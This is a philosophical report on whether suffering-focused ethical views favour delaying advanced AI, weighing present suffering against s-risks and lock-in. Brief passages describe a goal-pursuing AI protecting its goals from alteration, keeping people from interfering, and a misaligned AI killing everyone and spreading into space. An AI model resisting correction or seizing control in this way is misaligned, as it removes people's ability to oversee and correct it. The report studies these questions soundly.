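# Does suffering-focused ethics favour delaying AI?

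## The question and the terms it needs

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, over creating happiness. People who hold such views have written about artificial intelligence for about a decade, because AI systems more capable than humans could end a great deal of suffering or cause it on an unprecedented scale. The timing of such systems is a hard question for them, because delay would prolong today's suffering but may also give people more time to avoid building something terrible.

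Suppose the leading AI developers and their governments agree to hold off for two years on systems that could do most human intellectual work, including scientific research, and that the agreement holds. Someone whose first concern is suffering must decide whether to support the delay. During those two years, people would go on dying in pain from diseases that AI-assisted medicine might have cured, families would stay in extreme poverty, and factory farms would keep running (though it is far from obvious that AI would have helped the animals). She must weigh this against the chance, perhaps a small one, that two more years of preparation would stop an AI with badly chosen values from shaping everything that comes after. Both sides are hard to quantify, so two people who agree entirely about how bad suffering is can still disagree about the delay.

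### Suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and lock-in

Lukas Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for views that are mostly pluralistic, meaning that their holders think other things matter too. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views and have written an introduction to them, think a view can be suffering-focused to a greater or lesser degree, with no sharp cutoff. The range runs from negative utilitarians, who think only minimising suffering matters, to people who balance it against rights, autonomy and happiness. The main concern is severe suffering rather than discomfort. Knutsson and Vinding give the example of a person whose entire family has just been murdered, and point out that far more gruesome things happen.

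An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses an older wording, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Suffering on this scale is possible only if civilisation spreads into space or runs huge populations of digital minds that can suffer. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds can. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, so anyone who prioritises them does so because of their scale.

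Lock-in is a state in which the values that shape the future can no longer be changed. AI could cause it because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to protect that goal from alteration, since an altered version would pursue something else. If the system can also defeat its rivals and keep people from interfering, the goal would persist, possibly indefinitely. A two-year delay could matter to the far future only because of lock-in. Without it, later generations could notice and correct mistakes, and the exact date AI arrived would eventually stop mattering.

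### Three kinds of delay

In this report, a delay is any policy that makes highly capable AI arrive or be deployed later than it otherwise would. People use the word for at least three different things, which cause very different amounts of suffering.

The smallest kind of pause is by a single company, which stops training or releasing its strongest models for some weeks or months while its competitors continue. This may not slow the world's progress towards advanced AI, in which case it is hardly a delay in the sense just defined. It may still change which company develops advanced AI first, and how carefully.

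In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or governments slow AI development together, either for a fixed period or until they meet an agreed condition. The two-year case above is an example, and because it has an end date, one can at least try to estimate its downsides.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (the main online forum of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), describes an open-ended moratorium as a pause with no fixed, predictable expiry, though it need not last forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, has demanded an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. The essay connects his demand with the philosopher Toby Ord's older idea of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think before starting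 ambitious and irreversible projects. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, has suggested that this period might last a million years.

These policies should be assessed separately because the length of the delay matters. Someone might accept two more years of preventable agony in return for a given cut in risk but refuse twenty. She cannot calculate how much agony a moratorium would allow, because nobody knows how many years it would last.

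### The usual case for delay

The argument for delaying AI that effective altruists make most often does not start from suffering. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, described it as a two-step argument in a February 2025 forum post, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*. He based his description on years of discussions with people who favour delay, and acknowledged that not all of them reason this way.

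The opening step comes from "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, or 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10^29 if the people are digital minds. Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the early ones.

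He estimated that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the good future would last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose one hundredth of it, which is as much as the reduction in risk would secure in expectation. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the same reduction would justify an even longer delay, and any delay that people could realistically bring about would last decades at most.

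The other step is that advanced AI might drive humanity to extinction or permanently strip it of power, and that a delay would lower this risk by giving researchers time to work on safety and governments time to regulate. Together, the two steps strongly favour delay. People alive now would wait longer for cures, and many would die waiting, but their loss is negligible compared with 10^23 lives.

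Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that human extinction caused by AI would differ from extinction caused by an asteroid. The asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas the AI would still exist and could go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxies. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be horrifying for the eight billion people who die, but the astronomical future that Bostrom was counting would not be lost. In his view, people who treat the two catastrophes as equal care about the human species as such, which is not a utilitarian reason. The common reply is that AI successors might have no experiences at all, or might fill the universe with things of no value. Barnett thinks the worry about experience rests on a mistake about what consciousness depends on, and he sees no good evidence that AI values would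 be worse than human ones.

### Why a suffering-focused view needs its own argument

Most of that dispute matters little to someone who gives priority to suffering, because she cares more about who would suffer in the galaxies than about whether humans or machines get to enjoy them.

For this step, Bostrom openly assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He thought this a weak assumption, since most people believe that even present lives are worthwhile. Suffering-focused writers can grant it and still see no waste in the suns heating empty rooms with which his paper opens. Knutsson and Vinding compare relieving someone who is starving with creating an extra happy being. Failing to relieve the starving person leaves a victim with a complaint, whereas failing to create the happy being leaves no one worse off. They cannot find a moral failure in the second case, so they see nothing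 in empty space that needs fixing.

That is a strong position, and many suffering-focused people hold a milder one on which happy lives count for something. Even at a small weight, the happiness in 10^23 lives would count for a lot, but a future that large also contains an enormous amount of suffering. Suppose extinction would prevent a future containing happiness *H* and suffering *S*, and let *w* be the weight of a unit of happiness relative to a unit of suffering. Leaving aside everything else that may matter, that future is worth having only if *wH* is greater than *S*. If happiness and suffering count equally, *w* is 1, and a future with twice as much happiness as suffering passes the test. If *w* is one hundredth, the future has to contain more than a hundred times as much happiness as suffering. A larger future with the same ratio of happiness to suffering is no more likely to pass,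 because both sides of the comparison grow by the same factor.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, relays a comparison that makes the same point. Only preventing extinction is like buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks, while reducing s-risks is like making each ticket better.

None of this means that extinction would be good. On many suffering-focused views, death is a harm in itself and killing is wrong whatever it prevents, and an AI takeover could involve terrible suffering before it ended. But a suffering-focused person can no longer argue that even a slight cut in extinction risk outweighs whatever happens to the living in the meantime.

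The step about AI also cannot be reused unchanged, because it concerns a different risk. Advocates of delay mostly hope to gain time for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that solving alignment is probably neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Someone cruel could control a perfectly obedient system, while a disobedient one could kill everybody and then cover the planets with machinery that feels nothing, which would be a catastrophe but not an s-risk. So a delay that lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point might lower the probability of astronomical suffering by a quite different amount, or conceivably raise it.

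Barnett, who opposes delay, concedes that this leaves room for another argument. In the 2025 post he grants that a utilitarian could coherently support delay on the ground that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, would lead to immense suffering. The delay would also have to "genuinely act to mitigate these specific outcomes". He does not say that either premise is true, and a suffering-focused supporter of delay would have to show both. He complains that the people who call for delay rarely argue this way.

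Barnett argued in 2026 that anyone who defends delaying AI for the sake of the far future must show that delay would make that future lastingly better, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. Keeping AI from running the world for a few more years is not enough, he wrote, if it ends up running the world in the same way. He is right that defenders of delay must show a lasting improvement, and this applies equally to those who argue from suffering-focused ethics. The obvious way to show it is through lock-in. If the values of the first dominant AI systems will persist, then a delay that improves those values has a permanent effect, but whether delay would improve them is a separate question.

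He also said that a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. A ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not be, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die of disease and ageing. A suffering-focused person cannot simply adopt these judgements, because they compare deaths with deaths, and she needs to know how much pain came before the deaths and how much grief followed. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that the answer depends on the moral view. Those who care mainly about people who already exist have to balance speed against safety, and he returned to this problem in 2026 with a model of when to launch.

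### Waiting is also a choice

Delaying AI until people settle the moral views on which so much depends is not a neutral option, though much of the appeal of a long reflection comes from treating it as one. *Ongoing suffering*, meaning suffering that exists now and continues each year unless something ends it, would continue during the delay. Knutsson and Vinding hold that failing to prevent severe suffering is generally a grave moral failure, as causing it is. On that view, a person who supports a delay in order to work out her ethics is responsible for whatever suffering it prolongs.

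She is responsible only for the *relievable share*, the part of ongoing suffering that AI would end if it arrived on time. Most of the world's suffering over the next two years might continue with or without advanced AI. The relievable share could be large or close to zero. It could even be negative if AI added to suffering, for instance by making factory farming cheaper. In that case, the delay would prevent some suffering in the near term as well.

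Pressing ahead is not neutral either. Waiting has an advantage, because people can end a pause whenever they like but cannot end a lock-in. But the people reflecting on the question are mostly not the ones in pain, so they should be wary of their impression that waiting does little harm. Refusing to choose does not help, because it lets whoever is building the systems set the date.

The judgement takes six steps:

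1. Fix the moral view, including how much weight happiness and death get in it.
2. Estimate the relievable share, for people and for animals, over the length of the delay.
3. Estimate how likely AI is to cause astronomical suffering, and how far this particular delay would change that.
4. Compare the two by finding the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest cut in the probability of astronomical suffering that would make up for the ongoing suffering the delay prolongs.
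5. Decide what to do if nobody can estimate the long-term effect.
6. Choose among the policies on offer, some of which neither delay AI in general nor speed it up.

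## Which suffering-focused view is being applied

Two people who both prioritise reducing suffering can disagree about a two-year slowdown in AI. Suppose the slowdown would prolong some suffering that AI would have relieved, but slightly lower the probability of astronomical suffering. One person might oppose it because she thinks a man dying in agony this winter has a stronger claim to our help than any hypothetical victim of a future AI. The other might favour it because he thinks agony is equally bad whenever it happens, and there could be far more of it later.

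Most of their disagreement is then about three questions. Does a future victim count as much as a present one? Does a small chance of vast suffering count in proportion to its size, so that a one-in-a-million chance of sparing a billion people is worth as much as sparing a thousand for certain? Can benefits to others make up for someone's suffering?

### Counting nothing but suffering

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines strict negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to a sum of negative well-being no greater than any other available act would produce. Happiness is not counted, and suffering counts equally no matter when the victims live. A small chance of vast suffering counts in proportion to its probability, at least for someone who must go by expected results because she cannot know the actual ones.

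The main argument for leaving happiness out is that it is not really the opposite of suffering. Knutsson writes that he has never detected an experience of his own that was above neutral, and that he mostly felt relief at the high points of his life. If that is right, there are no positive experiences to weigh against suffering. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently, suggests that they may only be choosing different labels, and admits that he is unsure what more can be said. The view therefore depends on a description of experience that many people would not give of their own.

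The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that strict negative utilitarians would have to choose an empty world over one with billions of ecstatically happy people and a single brief toothache, which he calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create such a world, that anyone who tried could have spent the effort on preventing extreme suffering, and that rival theories also do badly in invented cases. Another philosopher, Johan Gustafsson, objects that a view that simply adds up pain would allow torture if it spared enough people a tiny pain. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, Vinding replies similarly that classical utilitarianism allows torture for tiny pleasures, which he thinks is worse. He may be right, but this answers only classical utilitarians. Someone could also conclude that tiny pains never add up to torture, which is a different suffering-focused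 view.

The best-known objection to strict negative utilitarianism is that the theory must be false because it wrongly implies that painlessly killing every sentient being would be right. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, because it implies that killing everyone and replacing them with slightly happier beings would be right, though this does not make either theory acceptable. Proponents also give practical reasons never to act on the supposed implication. They can achieve more by cooperating with people who have other values, wild animals would go on suffering with no humans left to help them, and sentient life could evolve again. An AI that killed everyone might spread beyond Earth and create far more beings that suffer.

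In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revised negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all life. His version counts frustrated needs, including the needs for autonomy and not to suffer. According to *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, a forum post about the article, he defers judgement on any case in which easing some people's frustration would worsen other people's, and calls for a fuller ethical analysis. Delaying AI is such a case, so his theory doesn't immediately settle whether to do it.

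### Counting suffering more heavily

Weak negative utilitarians give happiness less weight than suffering. In the notation used earlier, they judge an outcome by *wH* − *S*, with *w* below 1. Large enough benefits to others can therefore make up for suffering. Gloor roughly estimates that, in a comparison between extreme suffering and the best possible happiness, *w* has to be about one hundredth or one thousandth before the view clearly favours preventing bad futures over creating good ones. He adds that any such ratio means little unless it specifies which happiness and which suffering are being compared, since there is no uniquely correct way to measure them.

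If happiness is discounted by a weight *w* of one hundredth, a hundred years of happy life that new medicine would have added count as much as one year of equally intense suffering. The happiness people miss while waiting for AI therefore counts for a hundredth as much, while the pain they go through keeps its full weight. An estimate of the years of life lost to a delay is of little use to someone who applies this discount unless it separates the missed happiness from the suffering.

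Many people come to a view like this by introspection, because the worst suffering they can imagine seems much stronger than the best happiness. But this might be an accident of how brains evolved. Natural selection would have favoured animals that couldn't make themselves blissful at will, since a blissful animal neglects food and danger, but there was little need for a similar safeguard against animals torturing themselves. Future minds might not have that limit on happiness, and for them *w* might be close to 1. Gloor also sets out the opposing interpretation, that creating happiness would lack the moral urgency of relieving agony however intense the happiness became. This reply has force, but it may commit a weak negative utilitarian to more than she wants. If creating happiness is never urgent, she needs to explain why enough of it should ever justify someone's agony.

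### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

On a lexical threshold view, some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness elsewhere can compensate for it. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) states this for whole lives, as the claim that some tortured lives are so bad that adding even one makes any population worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. He shows that this follows from premises many people find plausible, but he does not claim that we should accept it.

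One premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. The other is that enough of these barely bad lives would outweigh any group of happy lives, making the world worse overall. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of barely bad ones. Then *n* tortured lives would be no worse than *nk* barely bad ones, which contradicts the first premise when *n* is large enough. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Enough barely bad lives can also cancel out any group of happy ones. Replacing those barely bad lives with one tortured life makes the result worse still, so no number of happy lives makes up for one tortured life.

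Crisp (2022), in *Pessimism about the Future*, applies the idea to a much shorter period, an hour of torture by electric shock. He claims only that it is as reasonable to think nothing could counterbalance that hour as to think something could. Most people who judge this have never been through anything like it, and even those who have may not remember how bad it was. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and found that once a pain had passed, she could remember having it but not what it was like.

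The usual objection starts with a spectrum of pain, from an hour of pain from a hangnail, which happiness can surely outweigh, through many very slight increases to an hour of torture. If happiness cannot outweigh the torture, one of those increases must turn pain that happiness can outweigh into pain that it cannot. Crisp replies that somewhere along this spectrum the pain takes on a new quality, agony. We can know that torture has this quality and a hangnail does not without knowing where it begins, just as we can tell that someone is bald without knowing which hair made the difference. A contributor to a forum discussion, *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, compares this to physics, where a trillion low-frequency radio waves cannot displace an electron but one gamma ray can. The comparison shows that nature contains thresholds, but the two sides disagree about whether moral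 importance has one.

Risk is a harder problem for the view. Mogensen mentions, but sets aside, the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that nobody can extend lexical theories to uncertain choices without absurdity. If any chance of extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, we should give up all ordinary goods to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. If we instead ignore chances below some cut-off, someone could impose many tiny risks, each permissible, until extreme suffering was almost certain.

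The lexical view's absurdity is less of a problem for delay, because there is extreme suffering on both sides. People are in agony today, and the AI may cause more of it. The lexical view ignores lesser harms and compares only the extreme suffering on each side. Which suffering counts as extreme depends on the threshold. A woman who has had a good life but spends her last month in unbearable pain falls below Crisp's threshold. She does not fall below Mogensen's, since her life as a whole was well worth living. Mogensen adds that someone could set the threshold so low that we cannot be sure anyone will ever live such a life. Hardly any present suffering would then be extreme enough to count against delay, and the possibility of something much worse later would settle the question in favour of delay. Someone who uses a threshold like Crisp's and ignores small probabilities would instead oppose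 delay, because today's agony is certain.

### Frustrated wishes and cravings

Some people become suffering-focused through a theory of what is good for a person. Antifrustrationism, which Christoph Fehige defended in 1998, is the view that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied one is no better than having no preference. In his example, we paint a tree in Sydney red and then give Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Her wish is satisfied, but we don't seem to have done her any good.

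Antifrustrationism seems to imply that a splendid life with one disappointed wish is worse than never having lived. Antifrustrationists can accept this about people who never come to exist, since nobody is there to miss anything. They can also point out that it does not carry over to people already alive, because someone who wants to go on living has a very strong preference that death would frustrate.

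Tranquilism is about experience instead. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) defines it as the view that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed and learning that we could have the most intense pleasure of our lives nearby if we got up and walked through the cold, though we wouldn't remember it afterwards. He thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed, because we need the pleasure only if we start craving it.

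The obvious difficulty for tranquilism is that it seems to rank the best moments of people's lives, such as holding one's newborn child, no higher than being comfortable in bed. Gloor answers that much of the appeal of such moments comes from the goals and relationships behind them, and that they lose a good deal of it if we imagine that they rest on false memories. He also says that tranquilism covers only experiences, so a tranquilist can still care about goals for their own sake and think that parents have gained something, though not in the quality of the moment itself.

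Neither theory by itself implies that anyone should act in a particular way. Someone who adds that we should minimise expected frustration or craving, for everyone at any time, will lean towards delay much as a strict negative utilitarian does. But the two theories differ about death. Suppose that delaying AI also delays a medical treatment, and an old man who very much wants to live dies peacefully in his sleep a year before it would have saved him. An antifrustrationist would say that the delay seriously harmed him. A tranquilist who cares only about experience would disagree and count only his family's grief.

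### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Most people find this intuitive when there is one dose of morphine for two patients. Formally, prioritarians add up *f*(*x*) for everyone, where *x* is a person's well-being and *f* rises ever more slowly as *x* increases. If *f* is ten times as steep for someone in agony as for someone comfortable, then a small improvement for the person in agony counts ten times as much as an equal one for the comfortable person.

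Prioritarianism is not obviously a suffering-focused view, since enough happiness can still make up for suffering. If relief for a torture victim counts a thousand times as much as an equal benefit to a comfortable person, 1,001 of the latter outweigh it. Someone who became a prioritarian out of concern for the victim may well find that intolerable. A prioritarian can reply by making *f* steeper at the bottom, so that the required number becomes enormous, or by going further. Knutsson cites the philosopher Joseph Mendola, whose principle is to look to the worst possible outcomes and improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world. That removes the trade-off, but it ignores how many people suffer slightly less than the worst-off.

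A prioritarian's view of delay depends on who the worst off are. People in extreme poverty are among them today, which counts against waiting. But if a badly designed AI could create beings much worse off than anyone now alive, those beings come first. A small chance of this counts in proportion to its probability if the prioritarian applies her weighting function *f* to how people end up. If she applies it to their prospects instead, someone with a tiny risk of torment and an otherwise good life does not count as badly off.

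### Putting present victims first

Unlike a possible victim of AI two centuries from now, a starving child already exists, and we know that she is suffering and what would help. On some duty-based views, we owe relief to people like her first, and may not neglect them to improve someone else's odds later. Knutsson and Vinding mention views on which people should mostly reduce suffering close to them. Two of their arguments for prioritising severe suffering also fit such a view well: that agony is an emergency, and that failing to prevent it wrongs an actual victim.

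The objection is that future victims will be actual victims too. Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It would be a poor excuse to say that the child did not exist at the time. A defender of present victims can agree and reply that the case is about causing harm. We may have a duty to avoid harming people in any century, but a stronger duty to rescue present people than future ones. If so, the case for delay depends on a person's role. An AI developer might be causing the future harm herself, which gives her a strong reason to wait, whereas a bystander deciding whether to support a slowdown is choosing between rescuing present and future victims.

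Some duty-based views do not put the present first. Knutsson and Vinding describe one by Ragnar Ohlsson, who held in 1979 that it is never acceptable to benefit people with acceptable lives if this results in someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. The principle does not rule out letting patients suffer during a delay to AI if the delay would spare other people unbearable suffering, because those people's lives would not otherwise be acceptable. It counts more clearly against hurrying AI to make comfortable people richer if the hurry exposes others to torment.

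People often cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, as evidence for the lexical view. Mogensen thinks it is better evidence that we must not use people in certain ways. When he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. If he is right, the story has little bearing on whether to delay AI, because people who support a slowdown are not using the sick, although they are failing to rescue them, which may be wrong.

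### How the views lean

The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the delay prolongs some suffering and slightly lowers the risk of astronomical suffering.

| View | Do future victims count equally? | Do small chances count in proportion? | Can benefits to others make up for suffering? | Leaning on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | For |
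| Suffering weighted more heavily | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a discount | For, though lost happiness counts a little against it |
| Lexical threshold | Yes | Disputed | Not for extreme suffering | For if small chances count, otherwise probably against |
| Antifrustrationism | Yes | Depends on the theory of action added to it | Not by creating satisfied beings | For if chances count, though deaths during the wait weigh against it |
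| Tranquilism | Yes | Depends on the theory of action added to it | Not by creating happy beings | For if chances count |
| Prioritarianism | Yes | Yes, if priority goes by how people end up | Yes, at a discount | For if AI's victims would be worse off than anyone today |
| Duty to present victims first | No | No | No | Against |

Whether a suffering-focused view favours delaying AI depends partly on the size of the risk and on what a delay would change. If the view weighs harms in proportion to their probability, a small chance of a large enough catastrophe can outweigh a great deal of present suffering, but this favours delay only if delay lowers the risk by enough. Someone who rejects that weighting might still support delay if they thought the risk was substantial. Someone who gives priority to those suffering now has no reason to oppose delay if AI would not have helped them anyway.

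### Gloor's test and extinction

Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. A view is *downside-focused* if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely, and *upside-focused* if it mainly recommends making good things happen. The classification therefore depends on facts as well as values. Two people with the same *w* can fall into different categories because one expects a much better future. Even a person who cares only about those already alive could be upside-focused, if she thought that AI could soon give them extremely long and happy lives and that the risks to them were small. She would then have a strong reason to oppose delay.

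Gloor argues that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be a priority on a downside-focused view, and might even be harmful, because extinction would probably keep civilisation from spreading into space and causing astronomical suffering there. He guesses that 80 to 93 per cent of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would merely postpone this expansion, so preventing them all would make expansion only 10 to 20 per cent more likely. He is unsure how to weigh this increase against the stability gained by avoiding the catastrophes. He insists that people with downside-focused views should not increase extinction risks, partly because they should cooperate with people who have other values.

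AI is an exception, because an AI that killed everyone might well expand into space in humanity's place. Reducing that risk could reduce astronomical suffering too, and Gloor thinks careful work on AI risk is probably good on both kinds of view. For a downside-focused person, though, the main reason to support a delay must be its effect on what AI does afterwards.

It is a mistake to treat all these views as one. Critics do this when they raise the world destruction objection against everyone who gives priority to suffering, though Knutsson and Vinding point out that it applies only to some of them. Supporters of delay can do it too. The argument from urgency is persuasive because of cases like someone who is starving now. Supporters who use it to show that suffering comes first, but then accept two more years of that starvation to slightly reduce a distant risk, have switched to a different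 view. They need a separate argument that future victims count equally and that a small chance of helping them counts in proportion to its probability.

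## The human suffering that a delay would prolong

Nearly everyone who prioritises suffering gives some weight to people who are suffering now, so to judge a delay they need to know how much of that suffering it would prolong. That depends on how much severe suffering there is in a year, for which there are published figures, and on what share of it AI would end, which nobody has measured. Counting every untreated cancer and every hungry child would overstate the harm of a delay, because AI would not help all of them as soon as it arrived.

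### Counting people in serious suffering

The best global figure for suffering from illness comes from work begun by the Lancet Commission on palliative care (care that relieves the symptoms of serious illness rather than curing it). The commission defined *serious health-related suffering* as the pain and severe distress of a life-threatening or life-limiting condition, or of dying, that people cannot relieve without medical help and that palliative care could relieve. Knaul, Arreola-Ornelas and colleagues estimate in *The evolution of serious health-related suffering from 1990 to 2021* that almost 73.5 million people experienced it in 2021, 74 per cent more than in 1990. Four fifths of them lived in low- and middle-income countries, and 63 per cent did not die that year.

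*Global Assessment of Palliative Care Need* (Kwete, Bhadelia and colleagues, 2024) calculates the figure of 73.5 million people from statistics on deaths and cases, rather than from a survey. It takes the numbers for 21 groups of conditions and multiplies each by the proportion of patients who probably suffer seriously. These proportions come from earlier studies and panels of palliative care specialists. For instance, the paper includes 90 per cent of people who die of most cancers but only 30 per cent of those who die of injuries, because many injured people die too quickly for anyone to treat their pain. It then adds two injured survivors for every person who dies of an injury.

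The commission also estimated that the 61 million people affected in 2015 suffered for at least 6 billion days in total, or about a hundred days each. It based the durations partly on a survey of 18 specialists in poorer countries, of whom 83 per cent answered the first round and 27 per cent, or about five people, answered the second. Nobody has updated the total number of days since. Estimates of the number of children affected have varied even more, from 1.2 million to 21 million. *Palliative Care for Children*, from the International Children's Palliative Care Network, reports a recent estimate of 10.6 million for 2023.

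The 21 groups include dementia but exclude depression, other mental illness and headaches, so the total misses much severe suffering. It is also too high in one respect, because it includes people who already get good care, though there are few of them. According to the Institute of Tropical Medicine (2026), only about 14 per cent of people who need palliative care receive it, leaving roughly 60 million without it. There is no comparable count of people with untreated severe pain, but ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, cites a World Health Organization estimate that up to 98 per cent of patients in low-income countries lack adequate pain relief.

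### Why deaths are a poor substitute

About 150,000 people die every day, and opponents of delay often quote figures like this because they are large and fairly reliable. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch also starts from the life expectancy of people already alive. But death counts don't measure suffering, since a man who dies suddenly of a heart attack counts the same as a woman who takes four months to die of bone cancer.

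The commission's figures show that death counts are a poor measure of suffering. The commission estimated that 25.5 million of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 had suffered seriously, so more than half of the dead had not, at least from the conditions it considered. Another 35.5 million people suffered seriously but survived the year, so a death count leaves them out.

His death may still matter, as it does to an antifrustrationist, and his widow's grief is suffering by anyone's definition. But the death and the grief are separate, and someone who has already counted the grief should not also count the death as suffering he experienced.

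Saving lives does not reliably reduce suffering either. Knaul and colleagues found that the number of people who suffered seriously without dying that year more than doubled between 1990 and 2021, while medicine improved a great deal. Population growth explains only half of the overall rise in serious suffering, and most of the rest comes from diseases such as cancer and dementia. Someone whom doctors save from pneumonia at fifty may have dementia at eighty. AI might cure dementia too, but not every life-extending drug will necessarily reduce suffering.

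### Cluster headache and the ceiling on disability weights

Health researchers measure the harm from illness as well as death in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the sum of the years people lose by dying early and the years they live with disability. To calculate the years lived with disability, researchers multiply the number of patients by the fraction of the year they spend with symptoms, and then by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead).

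Researchers set disability weights by surveying the general public with short descriptions of each condition. In *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023*, the GBD 2023 Headache Collaborators (2025) use a weight of 0.441 for a migraine attack and 0.037 for an ordinary tension headache. They estimate that migraine caused 40.9 million years lived with disability in 2023.

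Cluster headache, which is not among the three headache types they count, causes attacks of stabbing pain behind one eye. The attacks usually last between 15 minutes and three hours and can come several times a day for weeks. In an international survey, 1,604 patients rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. Patients who had given birth rated labour 7.2, and the few who had had gunshot wounds rated those 6.0.

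Around 3 million people have cluster headaches in a given year. A simulation based on medical studies of their attacks suggests that they spend about 74,000 person-years in pain annually. Even if every hour of that pain had a disability weight of 1, the highest the scale allows, the total would be 74,000 years lived with disability, less than one five-hundredth of the total for migraine. Surveying the public more carefully could not raise this total, because the scale does not let an hour of the worst pain a human being can feel count for more than an hour of being dead.

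For cluster headache to match migraine in total suffering, an hour of it would have to be more than a thousand times as bad as an hour of migraine. Some researchers think that pain intensities range over several orders of magnitude, though their evidence comes largely from small surveys. A person who accepts a threshold like Crisp's doesn't need to settle this question and can ask how much time people spend in agony. The same simulation suggests that each year about 13,600 person-years, or roughly 5 million days, are spent in pain rated 9 or above out of 10. Someone who accepts the threshold would therefore care a great deal about a delay that postponed a cure for cluster headache, while someone who looked only at DALYs would give it little weight.

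### Extreme poverty

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3 a day. The bank adjusts this line for prices to match what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021. It relies on household surveys of what people consume or earn, and uses growth figures to bring old surveys up to date. In its March 2026 update, including a single new survey from Pakistan added 21 million people to its estimate for the surrounding region.

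Living below the poverty line is not itself a kind of suffering. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) associates it with unmet basic needs such as food and shelter. Hunger is suffering, but some people on $2.90 a day are content much of the time, and some on $3.10 are miserable. It would therefore be a mistake to add the 811 million people who are poor to the 73.5 million who are seriously ill, and doing so would also double-count the many people who are both.

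A delay would do less harm if the suffering it prolonged would have ended soon anyway. The number of people in extreme poverty has fallen from around 2.3 billion in 1990, largely because the economies of East and South Asia grew, but the poverty rate has not changed since 2019. The World Bank projects that without stronger growth, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than today. The recent trend therefore doesn't suggest that extreme poverty would soon end without AI.

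### How AI could bring relief sooner

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for AI's benefits in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He thinks powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that much of the progress in these fields comes from a small number of discoveries, often made by the same few people, and that a great many AI scientists as able as those people would make such discoveries much more often.

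Others make the argument by counting researchers. Tens of thousands of people do the world's leading biomedical research. If AI could do their work, computers could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers. A cure for cancer that human scientists would have found in 2200 might then come within years.

The obvious objection is that a shortage of ideas is not the main thing holding medicine back. Scientists designed the first COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, but testing, manufacturing and distributing them took far longer. Even hundreds of millions of AI researchers could not finish a five-year trial in five weeks. Amodei accepts that experiments and regulation would slow progress, but replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Better drugs would need smaller trials. AI might also learn to predict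 side effects well enough to replace some human testing, although regulators would have to trust the predictions.

A decade of clinical trials would postpone the harm done by a one-year delay to AI without reducing it. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and leads to a treatment for a painful nerve disease that reaches patients in 2042. If AI arrives in 2031 instead, the treatment reaches them in 2043, and everyone it would have relieved in 2042 has another year of pain.

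More generally, let *S* be the severe suffering in a year, *R* the relievable share and *D* the length of the delay in years. If *S* stays roughly constant, the suffering that the delay prolongs is

*D* × *R* × *S*

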